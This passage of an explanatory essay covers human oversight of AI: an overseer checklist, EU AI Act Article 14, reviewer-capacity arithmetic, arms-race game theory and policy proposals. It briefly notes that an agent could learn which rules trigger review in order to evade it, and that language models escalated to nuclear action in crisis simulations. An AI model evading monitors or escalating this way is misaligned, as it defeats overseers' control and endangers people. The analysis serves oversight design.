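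4. **Authority.** She must be able to pass a rejected applicant without harming her own career, and the change has to take effect. *Human-controllable AI* makes the same demand for doctors who correct a diagnosis.
5. **A working way to stop.** The employer should decide beforehand what would make it suspend the software, and who can do so without waiting for the supplier. One trigger might be a pass rate for women below 80% of the rate for men, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination.
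6. **A fallback.** Somebody has to screen applicants while the software is off. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends interim manual screening, and a fresh look at past applicants whom a biased system may have wronged.

If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. An employer that has a stop button but has dismissed its recruiters will probably switch the software back on within a week, whatever problems it has found. It should practise working without the software, for example by screening one round of applicants a year by hand. This would also show whether the software was finding better people than the recruiters do.

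Even all six might not be enough for this system. If past managers gave poor reviews to people with foreign accents, the software may have learned to mark down accents, and it would be tracking the managers' prejudice. Each month, the recruiter could help only a few of the applicants it treated unfairly. It would be better not to use the software for this. Cases like this are why Green wants agencies to ask whether an algorithm is suitable before they ask who will supervise it.

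### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put several of these needs into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, for grading exams and for deciding who gets public benefits. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, makers must design these systems so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
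- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

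The law therefore covers information, competence, authority and stopping fairly well. But it doesn't set a minimum time for review, and its provision for a safe halt doesn't supply a fallback that keeps the work going. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since a radiologist who knows about the bias can still agree with a wrong suggestion. Green proposes requiring evidence that overseers actually catch mistakes, but the Act has no such requirement.

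Under the law the EU passed in 2024, Article 14 would have applied from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet in December 2026, and makers of hiring software have another year. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030.

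### How much can people review?

Even a reviewer who has all six items on the list can review only a limited number of actions. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A proper review takes six minutes, and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions they review, which is rather better than the people in Yan's experiment did.

| What people review | Actions reviewed | Hours a day | Harmful actions stopped |
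|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| A random 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.07 on average |
| The riskiest 5%, containing 8 of the 10 | 500 | 50 | 5.6 |

Reviewing every action would take 125 people working eight-hour days, and three harmful actions would still get through. If the reviewers also wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless actions, they would stop about 200 harmless actions a day to prevent seven harmful ones.

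The random sample takes little reviewer time but would stop only one harmful action every two weeks. It is no more efficient than full review, since both take about 143 hours for each harmful action stopped. Reviewing the riskiest 5% of actions takes about nine hours for each one stopped. With six or seven reviewers, the organisation would stop 80% as many harmful actions as under full review, for 5% of the work.

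This depends on the method for picking out the risky actions. If the riskiest 5% contained only two of the ten harmful actions, the same 50 hours would stop 1.4. A simple rule can flag payments above a certain size, but it will be much worse at flagging an ordinary-looking email that gives away a secret. An agent that wanted to avoid review could also learn what triggers the rule.

The organisation can check its method by reviewing a random sample of the actions it considers safe, but this is slow. Those 9,500 actions include only two harmful ones, so reviewers who looked at 100 a day would find one about every ten weeks. It could learn faster by planting fake harmful actions and counting how many reach a reviewer and how many the reviewer stops. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The fake actions also give reviewers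 something to find, which helps them stay alert.

The 70% may not stay the same either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor than older ones. Review during use is also only one kind of oversight. The institute's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists two others, audits before deployment and investigations after something goes wrong.

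With the best of the three methods, 4.4 harmful actions still get through each day, or about 1,600 a year, so the organisation also has to limit how much damage one unreviewed action can do. It could keep deleted files for 30 days, hold large payments overnight and give agents access only to what they need. An action that nobody can undo, such as publishing a customer's medical records, should always go to a person who has time to read it. These limits make the agents slower and less useful, so an organisation with faster rivals will be tempted to drop them.

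## Can human control survive competition?

Checking machines' work takes time, and keeping staff who could take the work back costs money. A country that does both may lose a war to one that doesn't. Companies face similar pressure from cheaper rivals, but a government can impose the same rules on all of them. No government has that power over armed states, so human control is harder to preserve when they compete.

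### A game between two armies

Imagine two rival countries that must each decide whether to let machines order strikes without a person's approval. If both keep people in charge, each gets 10 points. A country that delegates while its rival doesn't gains 4 points from having faster forces. The rival loses 8, assuming that falling behind an enemy hurts more than getting ahead of one helps. Delegation can also cause accidents, such as a machine mistaking an exercise for an attack. Each country that delegates therefore lowers *both* countries' scores by 1 point to account for expected accident damage.

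| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 10 each | A 1, B 13 |
| **A delegates** | A 13, B 1 | 8 each |

Each country does better by delegating, whatever the other does, just as each side does better by attacking in Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI. Both countries therefore delegate and get 8 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on such games, describes a defence minister with the same problem. A mutual limit on autonomous strike drones would leave both countries in "a solid but not dominant position", but the minister would do best by pressing ahead while the rival holds back.

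The result changes if accidents are likely to do more damage:

| Accident damage per delegating country | If the rival keeps people in charge | If the rival delegates | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delegate (13 beats 10) | Delegate (8 beats 1) | Both delegate |
| 5 | Keep people (10 beats 9) | Delegate (0 beats −3) | Both keep people, or both delegate |
| 9 | Keep people (10 beats 5) | Keep people (−7 beats −8) | Both keep people |

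When the damage is between 4 and 8 points, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so keeping people in charge depends on each trusting the other to do the same. If the damage is 5 points, a country should keep people in charge only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too.

All the numbers are illustrative, and leaders would act on their own estimates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threat from rivals, which would make delegation look more urgent than it is.

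### When restraint is stable

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get similar results from a fuller model, in which two states either race to build superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other cuts corners to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain, as does doubt that anyone can build superintelligence.

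Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what American presidents believe, and weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

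*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, racing is very dangerous, because China or Russia might attack American data centers before the project was finished, and losing control of the system would be a disaster for everyone.

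This is a good argument about superintelligence, but it doesn't help much with smaller steps. Letting software approve one more kind of target brings an advantage this year and only a slight risk of catastrophe. Each such step seems to belong in the top row of the table, even if all of them together would belong in the bottom row.

People may also respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their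 opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

The researchers looked for those last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a military accident could kill people on both sides. Still, if governments behave at all like these players, warnings about accidents won't be enough, and it will matter a lot whether each side can see that the other is holding back.

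### Can anyone see a breach?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a standard result that restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game repeats and the players are patient enough and can detect and punish breaches.

Suppose each round in the first table lasts a year, and a country that catches its rival cheating responds by permanently delegating too. A cheat gains 3 points a year while its breach is secret and loses 2 a year afterwards. If its rival finds out after one year, the cheat is worse off by the end of the third. If the breach stays secret for ten years, the cheat gains 30 points and takes another 15 years to lose them. If the first year's advantage is enough to win a war, there may be no later rounds in which the cheat loses points.

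Human control is very hard to inspect. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors solved a similar problem under a nuclear treaty. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. But no instrument can measure whether an officer really thought about a target. Even if inspectors could read a weapon's software, its owner could change it after they left.

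### Hill and Gerras's case against human control

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think competition will push people out of many decisions about force. In September 2024 they published three articles about "empowered military AI", meaning AI that makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions under great uncertainty.

Gerras and Hill (2024) argue that people overrate human intuition. Some think humans have spiritual access to the truth, a claim that no test could confirm or refute. Others trust the gut feelings that evolution gave us, but those feelings also make the earth seem flat.

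Experienced firefighters can often tell quickly what will work because they remember similar fires. But when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of crude statistical methods, the statistical methods did as well or better. Daniel Kahneman thought this was because experts develop good intuition only in a predictable environment, with plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. All of these are rare in war, and officers who make bad mistakes may be killed before they can learn from them.

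The conditions that weaken human intuition about war also make war hard for machines to learn. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no training data exists for fighting a nuclear war, and that an enemy could manipulate the data a machine receives. Weak human intuition therefore isn't yet a reason to prefer the machine.

Hill and Gerras's next article is more convincing. Hill and Gerras (2024) describe officers who have to approve decisions faster than anyone could consider them. They expect the officers to cope in ways that nobody planned:

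- approving decisions in bundles, without knowing much about each one
- accepting whatever the machine recommends
- changing the software's settings without permission, so that it consults them less often

They compare this to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through, so she has the belt run faster. If every strike had a signature, commanders could likewise assume that the people signing were keeping up, and increase the pace.

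Apart from the sitcom, their evidence about officers comes mainly from the interviews about Lavender, but experiments on people supervising AI suggest the same conclusion. People who are too slow to approve every shot can still set limits beforehand, as a ship's captain does with an automatic gun.

In the final article, Hill and Gerras (2024) explain why they expect America's rivals to build these systems anyway. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and fear falling behind the United States. Authoritarian rulers also worry that their own soldiers might turn against them. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras conclude that the United States should lead in building empowered military AI. They think arms control probably can't stop its development but could still prevent a costly arms race.

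A ruler who replaces soldiers because they might disobey him is protecting himself from a coup, not necessarily making his army better at fighting. Other countries would have no military reason to copy him. The article also calls it "inevitable" that AI will surpass human decision-making in war, yet asks for rigorous tests of whether it can.

Hill and Gerras say that moral objections have a poor record of limiting new weapons. One exception is lasers designed to blind people, which governments banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban. But those lasers were easy to give up because they offered little military advantage, whereas fast targeting software is much more useful.

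### What the Air Force's experiment tested

The US Air Force's DASH series has included some of the tests that Hill and Gerras wanted. In the third, held in September 2025, software and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to simulated battle problems. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

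The official account gives no such figure for the other tools. It also says the software took less than a minute, but a 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave about two.

The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and people under pressure forgot parts of it. The material was new to the software too, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and staff had to add the effects of weather by hand. Drafting options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model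 for producing a plan.

More importantly, the published figures compare software with people who had to write plans themselves, so they don't show what an army would gain by removing the person who chooses among the software's plans. If software needs one minute to draft options and an officer takes five to choose, the whole process takes six minutes instead of 19. Removing the officer would save another five minutes but also remove the person most likely to notice a bad plan.

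Choosing a plan gets harder when there are too many to read. In the previous DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Only 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, which would leave about 90 invalid plans in every 300, though a single adjustment would have raised the rate above 90%. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

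Later in the series, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew that worked both with and without the companies' tools. That is closer to the comparison that matters, but the Air Force hasn't published the figures.

### An interest in the enemy's officers

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, suggest that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A country could insist on this even if it didn't trust those people, as long as it thought machines without human compassion were more dangerous.

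In one experiment, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning didn't prevent it. Today's models are much more capable than any of these and may behave differently. But a government would still struggle to explain an attack its machine launched by mistake, or to convince others that the machine wouldn't do it again.

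In the first payoff table, B gains 3 points by delegating and A loses 9. A bargain is possible because A has a lot to offer in return for B's restraint, including restraint of its own.

But a country might want its enemies to be slow and human-run simply because they would be easier to beat, which gives it no reason to hold back itself. The enemies would suspect this motive. Both sides would still have to check each other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz admit that this may fail, as it did for biological weapons. Countries have never agreed on how to verify the 1972 ban on these weapons, partly because the same research has peaceful uses, and software is even harder to inspect.

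A more modest agreement might cover the systems where mistakes are most dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China might agree to keep people involved in early-warning systems, since neither wants an accidental war.

### What governments and companies have promised

The firmest promises of human control so far concern nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases". AI Frontiers notes that a US defence law also calls for this. Britain and France have made similar commitments. The statement by Biden and Xi is weaker than it sounds because, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, it was a sentence that appeared in two separate accounts of a meeting.

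Governments can fairly easily keep their promises to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. A country with missiles hidden on submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it gains little by letting a machine launch them sooner, and an accident could kill millions. Speed gives drone swarms a much greater advantage, and governments have promised much less about keeping humans in control of them.

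Several broader proposals came in November 2026. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". A week earlier, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that António Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta weren't among them.

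Two American proposals are more specific. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposes letting the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

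| Proposal | Does it bind anyone? | Who would check? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | No, Britain still has to negotiate it | Independent checkers, not yet agreed | Human oversight in general |
| UN framework | No, it is a call to write one | An independent body, not yet agreed | AI risks in general |
| Paris Call | No, and it sets no deadlines | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Testing and alerts about serious incidents |
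| SAFE AI Act | Only if it passes, and most of it would start 18 months later | A new US regulator | How companies develop AI |
| Amodei's plan | Only if Congress adopts it | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | How companies develop AI |

None of these would settle who may order a strike or who controls the wealth that machines produce. The two American plans would affect decision-making and enforcement in one important way, by letting officials stop a company from building a dangerous model. Otherwise, control of force depends mostly on national weapons rules and the unfinished UN weapons talks.

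The American plans would do most to change the incentives, because if every American company has to wait 90 days, none loses ground to another by waiting. But a foreign company wouldn't have to wait. If it was six months behind, the American companies could wait and still be ahead, but if it was one month behind, it might overtake them.

The Paris Call is weak, but its incident alerts could help. Governments that hear about more accidents may expect more damage from delegating to machines, and in the game, that expectation makes restraint easier.

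### Giving up autonomous general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute and one of Roussel's co-authors, wants to stop the race before it produces machines that people can't control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would instead build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. Tool AI could include a program that is brilliant at designing drugs but does nothing else, or a very knowledgeable general assistant whose work people direct.

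He proposes four measures:

1. Companies report how much computing power they use to train and run AI, and others verify it.
2. Governments set hard caps on both uses, partly through security features built into the chips.
3. Developers of AI that combines all three properties are strictly liable for harm, meaning that they pay even if they weren't careless. Developers of safer systems get some protection from this liability.
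4. Rules get stricter as systems get more dangerous.

This avoids part of the verification problem, because chips are much easier to count than acts of human judgment. Only a few companies make specialised AI chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory.

But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, a cap set today would allow 32 times as much effective computing in five years, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Some countries will also learn to make their own chips, and then inspectors would need access to factories and data centers that those countries want to keep secret.

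The caps would also miss many of the systems that threaten human control today. A drone that picks its own targets can run on a small chip and have no other use, so Aguirre's definition of AGI doesn't cover it. The definition also doesn't cover a benefits algorithm that no official can overrule. His plan would need separate rules for such systems, even if it prevented superintelligence.

Critics also say that such limits protect whoever is already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. He has a point, since a large company can afford lawyers, audits and resident evaluators much more easily than a new one can. But rules that apply only to the largest models would spare most newcomers. A hard cap could even help the leaders' closest rivals catch up, because it would stop the leaders first.

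The same objection is harder to answer between countries. Aguirre compares his long-term plan to the control of nuclear proliferation, but the main nuclear treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. A country behind in AI would have similar reasons to refuse a cap that let the leaders keep their best systems. A fairer agreement would make the leaders switch off any systems above the cap, but the leaders would then have more reason to refuse.
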